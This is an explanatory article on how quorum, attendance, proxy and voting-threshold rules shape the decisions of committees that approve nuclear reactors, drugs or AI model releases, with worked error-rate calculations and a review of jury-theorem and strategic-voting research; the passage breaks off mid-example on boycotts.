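# Quorum, attendance, proxy and voting rules in committees that approve high-risk technology

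## What an approval committee decides and how its votes are counted

An approval committee is a group of people who vote on whether a risky technology may go into use. For example, the five members of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) vote on matters such as operating licences for nuclear reactors. Similar groups decide whether a company may sell a drug or whether a spacecraft may fly. At an artificial intelligence (AI) developer, the equivalent is a release board, a group inside or attached to the company that approves model releases or advises on them. These groups all need rules on who must attend, who may vote and how many yes votes are enough, and a change in those rules can change the outcome even if no member changes their opinion.

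An approval committee can make two kinds of error. A false approval lets through something the members should have refused, such as a reactor with a faulty cooling system. A false rejection refuses or delays something they should have approved, such as a drug that would have saved lives. Requiring more yes votes makes false approvals rarer and false rejections more common.

Absent members cause a different problem. In *Commission Quorums*, a study of the rules of 76 US federal commissions, Bednar and Phillips (2026) give the example of a five-member body in which three members prefer option A and two prefer option B. If both supporters of B attend but only one supporter of A does, B wins against the wishes of most members. They call this a countermajoritarian error. They also describe a deliberative error, in which the members who attend think too much alike and miss what the absent ones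 would have told them. Both terms compare the result with what the full committee would have done, not with the facts about the reactor or the drug, which even a unanimous full committee can get wrong.

### From notice to appeal

A decision starts with notice of the meeting. The common law, the rules judges have built up through past cases, requires notice to every member. Otherwise, as Bednar and Phillips explain, some members could assemble a majority while the rest were away. The papers usually come with the notice. Under the rules of the German Ethics Council (2025), which advises Germany's parliament and government, members receive the agenda and documents at least ten days before an ordinary meeting. An extraordinary meeting requires only three days' notice.

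The NRC votes mostly in writing, on vote sheets that go with each staff paper. According to *Voting* (2016), a chapter of the agency's internal procedures, commissioners normally have 10 business days to vote, and about 60 for a final regulation. *Alternate Rulemaking Procedures for Finalizing Executive Order 14300 Rulemakings* (2026) temporarily shortens the period for final regulations to 10 or 15 business days for 17 rules, several of them on reactor licensing. It also drops the usual aim of giving the public seven days' notice before commissioners formally affirm their votes. The quorum and the required majority stay the same, but commissioners have less time to read before voting.

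Next, members with a conflict of interest withdraw, which is called recusal. If a member of the German Ethics Council and its chair disagree about whether a conflict exists, the other members decide without that member present. Recusal differs from abstention, in which a member who is entitled to vote chooses not to.

The chair or secretary then checks the quorum, the minimum attendance without which the committee cannot validly decide. Members who are present count as attending whether or not they vote. Some committees let an absent member send a proxy, who casts that member's vote with or without instructions. Others use an alternate, a substitute named in advance who attends and votes on their own judgement. A US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulation forbids proxies when commissioners vote on closing a meeting to the public. A travelling commissioner may still vote on a staff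 paper by telephone or e-mail through an assistant, but the assistant only registers the commissioner's own choice.

A composition quorum also requires certain kinds of member to be present, such as an independent expert. This is close to the original meaning of "quorum", which is Latin for "of whom". Bednar and Phillips trace the word to the commissions that English kings gave to justices of the peace. Two or more justices could decide a felony case, but at least one had to come from a list of named individuals. A modern example is the National Indian Gaming Commission, a three-member US regulator whose quorum is two members, one of whom must be the chair or vice-chair.

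According to *What is a quorum?*, a guide from the British Institute of Directors, a board needs a quorum throughout its meeting, so members should not leave if their departure would take it below the minimum. Without a quorum, the board can take a break, adjourn or reschedule. If it has voted without one, it must repeat the vote at a valid meeting.

After discussion, the members vote. An NRC vote sheet offers four choices: approve, disapprove, abstain and not participating. The secretary counts the votes, checks whether the yes votes reach the threshold (the number or share needed for approval), and then writes the record. The NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2026) on changes to its reactor oversight process has a column for each choice, with the commissioners' vote sheets and comments attached. Members of the German Ethics Council receive the minutes and have ten days to object.

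A committee's vote may be appealed or overridden. An appeal asks the committee, or a court, to look at the decision again. An override is a higher authority's decision to act against the committee's vote or advice.

### One set of votes, several results

A threshold such as "a majority" or "two thirds" is incomplete unless the rules also define the counting base, the total by which the yes votes are divided. The base can be the votes cast (yes and no only), the members present, or the full membership.

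Suppose that a committee has nine members and a quorum of five. Seven attend. Four vote yes, two vote no and one abstains.

| Rule for approval | Counting base | Yes votes needed | Yes votes received | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of votes cast | 6 | 4 | 4 | Passes |
| Two thirds of votes cast | 6 | 4 | 4 | Passes |
| Majority of members present | 7 | 4 | 4 | Passes |
| Two thirds of members present | 7 | 5 | 4 | Fails |
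| Majority of full membership | 9 | 5 | 4 | Fails |

The proposal in the second row passes with exactly two thirds, and would fail if the rules required more than two thirds instead of at least two thirds. In the fourth row, the abstention decides the result. Two thirds of seven is 4.67, so the proposal needs five yes votes, and abstaining has the same effect as voting no. If that member had been absent, the six others would still have met the quorum, and four yes votes would have been enough. In the last row, the number of yes votes required does not depend on attendance, so being absent or abstaining has the same effect as voting no.

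Turnout is the share of those entitled to vote who cast a yes or no vote. In this example it was six of nine, although attendance was seven of nine. Under a participation quorum, the vote is valid only if enough people take part, however they vote. An approval quorum requires the yes votes to reach a set share of everyone entitled to vote, such as "a majority of full membership".

A committee can use different bases for different purposes. The German Ethics Council needs more than half of its members for a quorum and takes ordinary decisions by a majority of those present. It needs a majority of all members to adopt urgent recommendations and two thirds of all members to amend its own rules. In general, the base widens as the decision becomes more serious or harder to correct.

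The U.S. Supreme Court held in *FTC v. Flotill Products* (1967) that, under the common-law rule, a majority of a quorum may act for the whole body if the quorum is a simple majority of the members and no statute provides otherwise. A nine-member committee could therefore act with five members present and only three yes votes, a third of its membership. Bednar and Phillips point out that the NRC has this kind of rule by statute: three of its five members make a quorum, and if only three attend, two can exercise the commission's authority. The gaming commission needs two votes from its three members for any action, so a majority of the full commission always supports its decisions.

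The NRC's statute refers to a majority of the members present, whereas the NRC chapter on voting compares approvals with disapprovals and leaves out abstentions. If two members approve a proposal, one disapproves and one abstains, it has two of the three votes cast but the support of only two of the four members present. Under a literal reading, it passes by the chapter's rule but not by the statute's.

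### Vacancies and recusals

The phrase "a majority of the members" is ambiguous when some seats are empty. A fixed quorum requires five members of a nine-seat commission to be present, however many seats are filled. An in-office quorum requires a majority of the people currently serving, so three members are enough if only five are in office. Legal treatises and court decisions disagree about which reading is the default for public bodies. American corporate law is more settled and counts the empty seats.

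Bednar and Phillips found that Congress had written a fixed quorum into the statutes of 28 of the 76 commissions they studied, and an in-office quorum into only four. The statutes of another 35 had no quorum rule. Nine of those 35 commissions had adopted an in-office quorum themselves, and six had adopted a fixed one. Bednar and Phillips infer that Congress tends to favour deliberation, while commissions want to keep working when seats are empty.

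A fixed quorum gives whoever appoints the members a reason to fill the seats, and it prevents a few remaining members from deciding for the whole committee. It can also stop work altogether. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears employment appeals from US federal workers, had no quorum from 2017 to 2022 and built up a backlog of 3,800 cases. Continuing without a quorum may only postpone the problem. When the National Labor Relations Board fell to two members, they kept deciding cases although the statute required three. In 2010 the Supreme Court ruled that they had lacked a quorum, which put more than 600 decisions in doubt, according to the National Law Review's *Labor Board Lacked Authority to Issue More 600 Decisions*.

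Recusals can shrink the quorum further. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer law, once required a majority of its members. Under the rule in the FTC's *Quorums* (2005), it needs only a majority of those in office and not recused, and it acts by a majority of those taking part. Applied to nine seats, two of them vacant and two held by recused members, the three kinds of quorum come out as follows:

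- five for a majority of all seats
- four for a majority of members in office
- three for a majority of members in office and not recused

With a quorum of three, two yes votes are enough to approve.

The FTC accepted that the participating members might reach a different result from the full commission, but replied that every quorum rule would fail this test unless it required all members to take part in every decision. This is a good answer to the demand for perfect representation, but it does not show how small a quorum is too small. If only one member is in office and free to vote, that member alone meets a majority requirement. The Legal Services Corporation, another body in the Bednar and Phillips study, prevents this by requiring a majority of directors in office, but never fewer than four.

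A quorum can also depend on whether a recused member who stays in the room counts as present. Allen, a specialist in local government law, argues in *Quorum Calculations* that such members normally do count, because under parliamentary practice a quorum depends on who attends, not who votes. In his example, a committee of six loses one member to resignation, three of the remaining five attend, and one of the three asks to be excused. The committee still has a quorum, although only two people will decide. The NRC, by contrast, leaves recused commissioners out of the quorum. Recusal can also change the number of members used to calculate the required majority. If the abstaining member in the nine-member example had instead withdrawn for a conflict of interest, and the rules no longer counted that member as present, four yes votes would have met the two-thirds requirement.

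### Binding and advisory committees

A binding committee's vote is itself the decision, and nobody may lawfully go ahead without its approval. For example, a reactor cannot run if the NRC denies it an operating licence. An advisory committee's vote goes to someone else, who decides. The NRC has advisory committees of its own. A statute created one of them, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which reports directly to the commission (NRC, 2017). A committee can therefore be created by statute and still have no power to approve anything.

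Whether a committee's vote is binding or advisory changes what a strict voting rule achieves. One missing yes vote can keep a reactor shut if the committee's decision is binding, but in an advisory committee it changes only the advice. The official who receives that advice may see a four-to-two vote as useful support even if it missed the formal threshold. An official needs no special power to go against advice, but needs legal authority to set aside a binding vote.

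### When there is no valid decision

The rules need a default outcome for when a committee has no quorum or its votes tie. For an approval, the default is usually that the technology stays out of use until somebody obtains a valid yes vote. The NRC's *Resolution of 2-2 Vote* (2011) applies this default to the ties that can occur when one of the five seats is empty. A tied vote denies a full-power operating licence, although in some cases the commission may wait until a fifth member arrives. The NRC's procedures of August 2026 still list an appendix on tied votes (NRC, 2026).

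Even at the NRC, a tied vote does not always defeat a proposal. If the commissioners tie on an application to export nuclear material or equipment, the application goes to the President. If the staff already have authority to act and have only asked for the commissioners' views, they may go ahead after a tie. A commissioner who asks for more time to respond to a staff paper also gets it on a tie, because refusing the request takes a majority.

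Electricity pricing has the opposite default. A utility that wants to change its rates files them with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), and rejecting the change takes a majority vote, as FERC's *Brief for the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission in Opposition* explains. If the commission does nothing for 60 days, the new rate takes effect. In September 2014, four commissioners could not agree on a filing by the operator of New England's power grid, and it came into force the day after the deadline, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *House Passes Fair RATES Act to Provide for Rehearing*. A later two-to-two split let through a proposal for a new electricity market across several south-eastern states, as Judge Wilkins (2023) recounted in a federal appeals court opinion. Appealing such an outcome used to be awkward because there was no majority decision to challenge. In 2018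 Congress gave parties an express right to have a court review what Judge Roth, in another appeal, called "action by inaction".

A default of "no" keeps existing arrangements in place, which is not always the safer option. *NRC Stalemates on Security Improvements*, by the watchdog group POGO, describes two tied votes at the NRC within two weeks. One defeated a staff proposal to tell the public more about the results of security inspections at nuclear plants. The other defeated a proposal for a more realistic version of the attack that plants must be ready to repel. Approving the proposals would have tightened security, but the ties left the existing rules in place.

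## How many yes votes to require

The number of yes votes a committee requires determines how often its members' mistakes become wrong decisions. The oldest result on this question is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that it applies to a group choosing between two options, such as guilty and innocent, by majority vote. The theorem assumes that each member is more likely to be right than wrong (competence) and that one member's mistake does not make another's more likely (independence). If both assumptions hold and all members are equally accurate, a larger group is right more often than a smaller one, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as it grows.

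If each member is right 70% of the time, a majority vote of three members is right 78.4% of the time, and a majority vote of nine 90.1%. If each member is right less than half the time, adding members makes the majority less accurate. With nine members who are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right 26.7% of the time.

### Error rates for a committee of nine

The theorem covers only majority voting and does not distinguish false approvals from false rejections. The binomial formula gives both error rates for any threshold. In a nine-member committee whose members each judge correctly with probability 0.7, an unsafe system gets a yes from each member with probability 0.3. The probability that it gets exactly *j* yes votes is

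C(9, *j*) × 0.3^*j* × 0.7^(9 − *j*)

where C(9, *j*) is the number of ways to pick *j* members out of nine. For six yes votes this is 84 × 0.000729 × 0.343, or 2.1%. If the committee requires six votes, it also approves the system with seven, eight or nine, and adding those probabilities brings the false approval rate to 2.5%. To find the false rejection rate, one swaps 0.3 and 0.7 and adds up the cases in which a safe system gets five yes votes or fewer.

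| Yes votes required | Unsafe systems approved | Safe systems rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| 6 | 2.5% | 27.0% |
| 7 | 0.4% | 53.7% |
| 8 | 0.04% | 80.4% |
| 9 | 0.002% | 96.0% |

Requiring six yes votes instead of five removes about three quarters of the false approvals but nearly triples the false rejections. If seven are required, the committee rejects more than half of all safe systems. The table assumes that all nine members attend and vote according to their own judgment. If a member is absent or votes no for fear of blame, rejection is even more likely.

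### Costs and prior odds

Which row of the table is best depends on how bad each error is and on how many of the proposals are safe to begin with. Li and Suen (2009), in *Decision-making in Committees*, a review of the economic theory, give the basic rule. A member should prefer to approve if

(probability that it is unsafe) × (cost of a false approval) < (probability that it is safe) × (cost of a false rejection)

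The votes change these probabilities. In the nine-member committee, each yes vote multiplies the odds that the system is safe by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and each no vote divides them by the same number. After *y* yes votes and 9 − *y* no votes, the odds have changed by a factor of (7/3)^(2*y* − 9). The committee should therefore approve if

(7/3)^(2*y* − 9) > *R*

where *R* is the cost of a false approval divided by the cost of a false rejection, multiplied by the odds against safety before the vote. Each threshold is best for a certain range of *R*:

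| *R* | Best threshold |
|---|---|
| 0.43 to 2.3 | 5 |
| 2.3 to 12.7 | 6 |
| 12.7 to 69 | 7 |
| 69 to 377 | 8 |
| 377 to 2,050 | 9 |

If half of all proposals are safe and a false approval is ten times as harmful as a false rejection, *R* is 10 and the committee should require six votes. If a false rejection counts as one unit of harm, the average harm per proposal is 0.26 at six votes, compared with 0.54 at five and 0.29 at seven. Eight votes are best if a false approval is a hundred times as harmful as a false rejection. If *R* is above 2,050, even a unanimous vote is not enough evidence to approve.

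Prior odds can matter as much as the harm from each kind of error. If staff screen proposals so well that nine out of ten are safe, the odds against safety are 1 to 9. If a false approval is still ten times as bad as a false rejection, *R* falls to 1.1 and a simple majority is best. A committee that copies a strict threshold from another body may reject too many proposals if its staff have already removed most of the unsafe ones.

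Members may also disagree about *R*. Li and Suen point out that a member can lean towards rejection either because they fear accidents more or because they expect more proposals to be unsafe. Two members with different reasons but the same *R* prefer the same threshold, so no one can tell their reasons from their votes alone.

### Weighting members by skill

Equal votes are best only if the members are equally accurate. In *Conflicts and Common Interests in Committees*, Li, Rosen and Suen derive the best way to combine evidence from members whose observations are independent. Each member's likelihood ratio is the probability of that member's evidence if the proposal is good, divided by its probability if the proposal is bad. The committee should multiply these ratios and approve if the product is at least as large as the harm of approving a bad proposal relative to the harm of rejecting a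 good one, adjusted for the prior odds.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so each member's vote gets a weight. For a member who is right with probability *p*, whether the system is safe or not, the weight is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), known as the log-odds. It is 2.20 for a member who is right 90% of the time, 0.85 at 70% and zero at 50%. A specialist with 90% accuracy should therefore count for about 2.6 ordinary members with 70% accuracy. If five ordinary members vote yes while the specialist and three other ordinary members vote no, a simple majority rule would approve the system. But if the system was thought equally likely to be safe or unsafe before the vote, the probability that it is safe given these votes is only 38%.

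A member's yes and no votes can also deserve different weights. An engineer might vote yes on 95% of safe systems and 50% of unsafe ones. A yes from this engineer multiplies the odds of safety by only 1.9, but a no divides them by ten. Committees therefore have reason to pay special attention to an objection from someone who rarely objects.

The main difficulty in weighting members' votes by accuracy is estimating that accuracy. Few committees decide enough comparable cases whose outcomes they can later check. A false rejection is especially hard to detect because the system never goes into use.

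Li and colleagues show that when members are asked for finer judgements than yes or no, such as a score from one to ten, those who weigh the two errors differently have a reason to exaggerate. A member who wants a lower bar than the others gives a nine when the evidence supports a seven, and the others lower their scores to compensate. The more the members' interests conflict, the fewer categories they can use credibly. A yes-or-no vote loses information about how strong each member's evidence is, but it leaves less room for exaggeration.

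### When members share the same evidence

Members of a safety committee usually read the same papers, so their errors are not independent. For example, a flawed test report might make every member judge an unsafe system safe, and this might happen with 10% of unsafe systems. If the members judge the other 90% independently, as before, the false approval rate is

0.1 + 0.9 × (the rate with independent errors)

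| Yes votes required | False approvals, independent errors | False approvals, shared report |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.9% | 18.9% |
| 6 | 2.5% | 12.3% |
| 7 | 0.4% | 10.4% |
| 8 | 0.04% | 10.0% |
| 9 | 0.002% | 10.0% |

With a higher threshold, the committee rejects more safe systems, but the false approval rate cannot fall below 10% because all nine members vote yes when the report is misleading. Going from six votes to seven lowers false approvals by less than two percentage points and raises false rejections from 27.0% to 53.7%.

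Some of the extra false approvals occur because the report reduces how often each member recognises an unsafe system, from 70% of the time to 63%. But if nine members with 63% accuracy made their mistakes independently, only 1.6% of unsafe systems would get seven yes votes. Most of the difference between 1.6% and 10.4% arises because members make the same mistake at the same time.

Shared evidence also makes a unanimous vote much less informative. Nine independent yes votes multiply the odds of safety by about 2,050. With the shared report, at least 10% of unsafe systems get all nine votes, so unanimity could multiply the odds by at most ten, even if every safe system got nine votes too. In this example only 4% of safe systems do, so a unanimous vote lowers the odds of safety. Real members would probably agree more often about safe systems, because a sound report would persuade them together,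 but the limit of ten would remain.

*Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2016) argues that the two assumptions of most jury theorems, competence and independence, are in basic tension. In the example of the flawed report, members are right more often than not across all unsafe systems, but their errors are linked. Within the cases where the report misleads, the report explains the link between their errors, but every member is wrong. Dietrich and Spiekermann reject the conclusion that very large groups are infallible, because it rests on premises that nobody has justified.

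A second team's report can reduce false approvals if it uses different evidence. If each report misleads in 10% of cases, independently of the other, and the members go wrong together only when both mislead, the shared error falls to 1%. False approvals are then 3.5% with six votes and 1.4% with seven, with no increase in false rejections. A second team that uses the first team's test data would help much less.

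### Strategic voting under unanimity

So far, we have assumed that each member votes yes if they judge the system safe and no otherwise, which economists call sincere voting. In 1996 Austen-Smith and Banks pointed out that sincere voting can be irrational even if all members want the same thing. As Li and Suen explain, a vote matters only if it is pivotal, meaning that it changes the result. A rational member should therefore consider how the others would have to vote for that member's vote to be pivotal.

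Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, applied this reasoning to juries that must be unanimous to convict. Approving an unsafe system corresponds to convicting an innocent defendant. If a committee of nine requires nine yes votes, a no vote from a member who judges the system unsafe changes the result only when the other eight vote yes, because any other no vote would block the proposal anyway.

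If the others vote sincerely, their eight yes votes mean that eight people independently judged the system safe. Those judgements and the doubting member's own together multiply the odds of safety by (7/3)^7, or about 377. If half of all proposals are safe, the system has a 99.7% chance of being safe, and the doubting member should vote yes.

The other members can reason in the same way, however. If they all vote yes whatever they think, their votes contain no information. The doubting member then has only their own judgement to go on and should vote no. The equilibrium, in which no member would gain by voting differently, lies between these extremes. Members who judge the system safe always vote yes, and those who judge it unsafe vote yes with some probability *s*. At this probability, voting yes and voting no are equally good for a doubting member:

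((0.7 + 0.3*s*)/(0.3 + 0.7*s*))^8 × 3/7 = *C*

Here *C* is the loss from a false approval divided by the loss from a false rejection, and half the proposals are safe. The first term is the evidence from eight yes votes, and 3/7 is the evidence from the member's own unfavourable judgement.

If the two errors are equally bad, *s* is 0.77. Each member then votes yes on an unsafe system with probability 0.836, and the system gets all nine votes 20.0% of the time. A safe system is rejected 48.0% of the time. Both errors are more common than under a simple majority, where each occurs in 9.9% of cases. Feddersen and Pesendorfer also found that wrongful convictions can increase with the size of the jury. Under the formula, the false approval rate rises from 14.1% with three members to 20.0% with nine, and approaches 22.7% as the committee grows.

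Whether unanimity approves more unsafe systems than a lower threshold depends on how much worse a false approval is than a false rejection. If it is ten times as bad, *s* is 0.35, and unanimity leads to false approvals in 0.4% of cases and false rejections in 86.0%. That false approval rate is about 200 times the rate under sincere voting, but lower than the 2.5% for a threshold of six.

Strategic voting does not cause this problem if the threshold matches the members' own view of the cost ratio. At a cost ratio of ten, the best threshold is six. A member's vote then decides the result only if exactly five of the other eight members vote yes. In that case, a favourable judgement from the member brings the odds of safety to 12.7, which is high enough to approve, and an unfavourable one brings them to 2.3, which is too low. Each member should therefore vote sincerely.

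The same effect can occur when each member judges a different part of the proposal. *Biased Experts, Majority Rule, and the Optimal Composition of Committee* (Name Correa and Yildirim, 2020) models a committee in which each expert privately assesses one attribute, such as one discipline's part of an interdisciplinary project. As the committee requires more yes votes, experts accept weaker results in their own field, because they expect the other fields to look good whenever their own vote matters. Experts who care only about their own field do not lower their standards. A reactor committee with a higher threshold might therefore get a more lenient vote from a seismologist who considers the whole plant than from one who considers only earthquakes.

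### Laboratory tests

*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) tested the theory with groups of three and six people, who voted under majority or unanimity rules, with or without a straw poll beforehand. Under unanimity, many participants voted for the equivalent of conviction even though their own information pointed to innocence. Participants with such information did so 36% of the time in groups of three and 48% in groups of six, according to the summary in *An Experimental Study of Strategic Voting and Accuracy of Verdicts* (Anderson, Holt and colleagues, 2022).

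This supports the idea that people think about when their vote matters. But the groups' decisions did not match the theory's prediction. The rate of false convictions fell from 19% in groups of three to 3% in groups of six, although the theory predicts a rise. In groups of six, unanimity also produced fewer false convictions than majority voting.

Small departures from the theory can cause a difference like this. For a group of six whose members are each right 70% of the time and consider wrongful approval and wrongful rejection equally bad, the formula predicts that 65% of doubting members will vote yes, giving a false approval rate of 19%. If only 48% do so, the rate falls to about 7%, because approval requires all six votes and the lower chance of each yes vote compounds across the group.

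Anderson and colleagues used groups of 12 and made wrongful convictions more costly. Participants saw a marble from either a red cup (guilt) or a blue cup (innocence), and three quarters of the marbles in each cup matched its colour. Everyone earned four dollars for a correct group decision, two dollars for a wrongful acquittal and nothing for a wrongful conviction. When people voted simultaneously under unanimity, those who had seen a blue marble voted to convict only 19% of the time, whereas the theory predicted 72%. Those who had seen a red marble did so 78% of the time, whereas the theory predicted they always would.

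In 60 rounds, these simultaneous votes never produced a unanimous conviction, even though the guilty cup was as likely as the innocent one. At the observed voting rates, 12 people would all vote to convict a guilty defendant less than 1% of the time. Another 60 rounds, in which conviction required ten of the 12 votes, produced two convictions, both correct. The main danger of requiring unanimity in this experiment was therefore false rejection, as in the table for sincere voting.

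These experiments used students, coloured marbles and stakes of a few dollars, and participants knew exactly how reliable their information was. Members of a safety committee have to judge the quality of the evidence, and they usually talk to each other before they vote.

### Discussion before the vote

If members share what they know before voting, they no longer need to infer what the others know from the possibility that their own vote is pivotal. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan 1997) adds two features of real trials to the model. Jurors can communicate, and a jury that fails to agree causes a mistrial instead of an acquittal. The paper identifies conditions under which jurors vote sincerely, and shows that unanimity then leads to fewer errors than any other rule. An approval committee has something like a mistrial if a single no vote can send a proposal back for more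 tests instead of rejecting it permanently.

In the straw polls run by Guarnaschelli and colleagues, about 90% of participants voted according to their private information. When the poll was not tied, 83% of their final votes followed its result. This suggests that even very simple communication can reduce the problem.

The theory is less favourable to unanimity when members disagree about how bad each kind of error is. Li and Suen report Coughlan's finding that members can share all their information under any voting rule if their preferences are identical, but not if they know their preferences differ. They also describe examples by Austen-Smith and Feddersen in which members who are unsure of each other's preferences can fully reveal their information under majority rule but not under unanimity. In *Judging the Jury Vote* (Chen 2002), Feddersen says that unanimity seems to promote discussion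 less well than some people had thought. A unanimity rule is therefore safest in a committee whose members broadly agree on how much worse one error is than the other.

### Persuading a cautious official

All of this concerns committees whose vote is binding. When a committee only advises, the official who receives the advice in effect decides how many yes votes are enough. In *Voting to Persuade*, Wong, Yang and Zhao (2022) argue that unanimity can be useful in advisory committees, such as those that advise the US Food and Drug Administration on whether to approve drugs, even though it combines members' information poorly.

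In this model, the committee members all weigh false approvals and false rejections equally, while the official considers a false approval worse. The official sees every vote before deciding. No rule requires the official to approve after, say, five yes votes out of nine, so the official approves only if the votes are convincing enough. The members know this and take it into account when they vote.

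If the official requires more yes votes, two opposing effects follow. More yes votes are stronger evidence of safety, which Wong and colleagues call the consensus effect. But members also vote yes more readily, so each yes vote is weaker evidence, which they call the strategic effect. They prove that the consensus effect is stronger if members have finely graded evidence and the distributions of that evidence meet certain conditions, which normal distributions do. If any voting rule lets the committee influence the official, unanimity does too, and sometimes only unanimity does. With unanimity, a large enough committee can persuade even a very cautious official.

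The table below applies their condition to nine members. In the middle column, each member has only a favourable or unfavourable judgement that is right 70% of the time, as in the earlier examples. In the right-hand column, each member sees a score that averages +1 for safe systems and −1 for unsafe ones, with a standard deviation of one. Half of the proposals are safe, and all members use the same strategy. The figures are the highest ratio of the harm from a false approval to the harm from a false rejection at which the official would still follow the committee.

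| Yes votes required | Favourable or unfavourable judgement | Graded score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 | 5.3 |
| 6 | 4.6 | 6.7 |
| 7 | 3.6 | 9.0 |
| 8 | 3.0 | 13.7 |
| 9 | 2.6 | 28 |

When members' scores are graded, an official who considers a false approval 20 times as bad as a false rejection would ignore a committee that decides by simple majority but follow one that requires unanimity. Members vote yes if their score is above zero under a majority rule, or above about −1.5 under unanimity, so a no vote under unanimity is a rare and serious warning. Unanimity is less accurate, however, with false approvals in 3.3% of cases and false rejections in 5.7%, compared with 0.7% each for a simple majority.

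In the middle column, by contrast, six votes persuade the most cautious official, and unanimity does little better than a simple majority. This is because members cannot lower their standard gradually. They can only start voting yes on unfavourable judgements, which quickly makes their yes votes less convincing. Wong and colleagues also found that models with only two possible signals give very different results from those with graded scores, and that using several levels of evidence narrows the difference. Their defence of unanimity is therefore stronger for members who study detailed test results than for members who each receive a single pass or fail.

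Members also need independent evidence. If one shared report misleads every member into voting yes on 10% of unsafe systems, a unanimous vote multiplies the odds that a system is safe by at most ten. An official who starts from even odds and considers approving an unsafe system 20 times as bad as refusing a safe one should therefore refuse even after nine yes votes.

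## How a quorum changes attendance and outcomes

The error rates so far assume that all nine members attend, but some will be ill or travelling. An absence has the same effect as a no vote if approval requires a set share of the full membership, but not if it requires a set share of the members present.

Suppose that a proposal needs six yes votes from a nine-member committee, and that each member independently votes yes with probability 0.3 if the system is unsafe and 0.7 if it is safe. With all nine present, the committee approves 2.5% of unsafe systems and rejects 27.0% of safe ones. If three members are away for reasons unrelated to the proposal and six yes votes are still required, everyone present must agree. The committee then approves 0.07% of unsafe systems (0.3^6) but rejects 88% of safe ones (1 − 0.7^6). If the rule is instead two thirds of those present, four yes votes are enough,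 and the committee approves 7.0% of unsafe systems and rejects about 26% of safe ones.

The table gives the results for other levels of attendance. In each pair of figures, false approvals come first and false rejections second.

| Members present | Six yes votes required | Yes votes that make two thirds of those present | Two thirds of those present required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2.5% / 27.0% | 6 | 2.5% / 27.0% |
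| 8 | 1.1% / 44.8% | 6 | 1.1% / 44.8% |
| 7 | 0.4% / 67.1% | 5 | 2.9% / 35.3% |
| 6 | 0.07% / 88.2% | 4 | 7.0% / 25.6% |
| 5 | 0% / 100% | 4 | 3.1% / 47.2% |

When approval requires six yes votes, each absence makes approval harder. Under the two-thirds rule, the error rates rise and fall with attendance because the committee has to round up to a whole number of votes. A meeting of six and a meeting of five both need four yes votes, which is 67% of six but 80% of five, so the false rejection rate nearly doubles if one of six members leaves early.

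These figures also hold only if members' absences are unrelated to their opinions. Suppose that five of the nine members favour a proposal and four oppose it, and that three of the opponents cannot come on the chosen day. The proposal passes by five votes to one under the two-thirds rule. With everyone present, it would have failed, because five votes to four is short of two-thirds. A chair who knows the members' diaries could choose such a day. Either a quorum of seven or a requirement of six yes votes would prevent this.

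### The price of a high quorum

A high quorum also makes cancelled meetings more likely. If each member attends with probability 0.8, independently of the others, the binomial formula gives the chance of reaching each quorum. The last column applies if the committee keeps calling meetings until one reaches quorum.

| Quorum | Meetings that reach it | Average number of meetings needed |
|---|---|---|
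| 5 | 98.0% | 1.0 |
| 6 | 91.4% | 1.1 |
| 7 | 73.8% | 1.4 |
| 8 | 43.6% | 2.3 |
| 9 | 13.4% | 7.5 |

Vacancies make a high quorum much harder to reach if the quorum is a fixed number of members. With one of the nine seats empty, the chance of reaching a quorum of seven falls from 74% to 50%, and with two seats empty it falls to 21%.

Members may also be absent together, for example because of a holiday or a conference. If, at one meeting in ten, such an event lowers each member's chance of attending to 50%, the committee reaches a quorum of five 93% of the time instead of 98%, which more than triples the number of meetings without a quorum.

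A composition quorum can invalidate many meetings or very few, depending on how many people can satisfy it. If one of the five members needed for a quorum must be a named expert, the chance of a valid meeting falls from 98% to 79%, because the expert is away a fifth of the time. If any one of three experts will do, the chance is 97.5%.

The next table compares quorums and thresholds by combining attendance and voting in one calculation. Attendance is still 0.8, and a meeting without a quorum counts as a rejection because the technology stays out of use. The last column gives the average harm per proposal, again assuming that half of all proposals are safe and that a false approval is ten times as harmful as a false rejection.

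| Rule | False approvals | False rejections | Average harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six yes votes, full attendance | 2.5% | 27.0% | 0.26 |
| Six yes votes | 0.8% | 61.5% | 0.35 |
| Five yes votes | 4.2% | 35.5% | 0.39 |
| Two thirds of those present, quorum of five | 3.0% | 37.4% | 0.34 |
| Two thirds of those present, quorum of seven | 1.6% | 54.0% | 0.35 |

Raising the quorum from five to seven roughly halves false approvals, partly because meetings of five or six members can no longer decide and partly because fewer meetings reach any decision. The average harm hardly changes. Under these assumptions, getting all nine members to attend would help more than any change in the quorum. If the committee can meet again a week later, a missed quorum is much less harmful than a rejection, and the higher quorum looks better than in the table.

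### Staying away to defeat a proposal

A quorum may give members who oppose a proposal a reason to stay away. Suppose a committee of nine has a quorum of seven and decides by a majority of votes cast, and six members support a proposal while three oppose it. If everyone attends, the proposal passes by six votes to three. If the three opponents stay away, only six members are present, one short of the quorum, and the committee cannot decide.

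In a committee of nine with a quorum of *q*, any 10 − *q* members can block a decision by staying away. If the quorum is five, blocking takes five members, who could have voted the proposal down anyway. If the quorum is seven, three members can block the proposal, even though the voting rule gives them no veto.

Opponents of a proposal can stay away to deny the committee a quorum, and ordinary absences among the other members make this easier. If a nine-member committee has two opponents and each of the other seven members attends with probability 0.8, it reaches a quorum of seven 85% of the time when both opponents attend. When both stay away, all seven others must come, which happens only 21% of the time. With a quorum of five, the same boycott reduces the chance of a valid meeting from 99.5% to 85%.

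A participation quorum creates the same incentive because it counts votes on both sides, but an approval quorum does not, because only yes votes count towards it. *Experimental evidence that quorum rules discourage turnout and promote election boycotts* (Aguiar-Conraria, Magalhães and Vanberg, 2013) illustrates the difference with nine voters and a coin toss to settle ties. Suppose the last voter is an opponent, and the other eight have cast two yes votes and one no vote.

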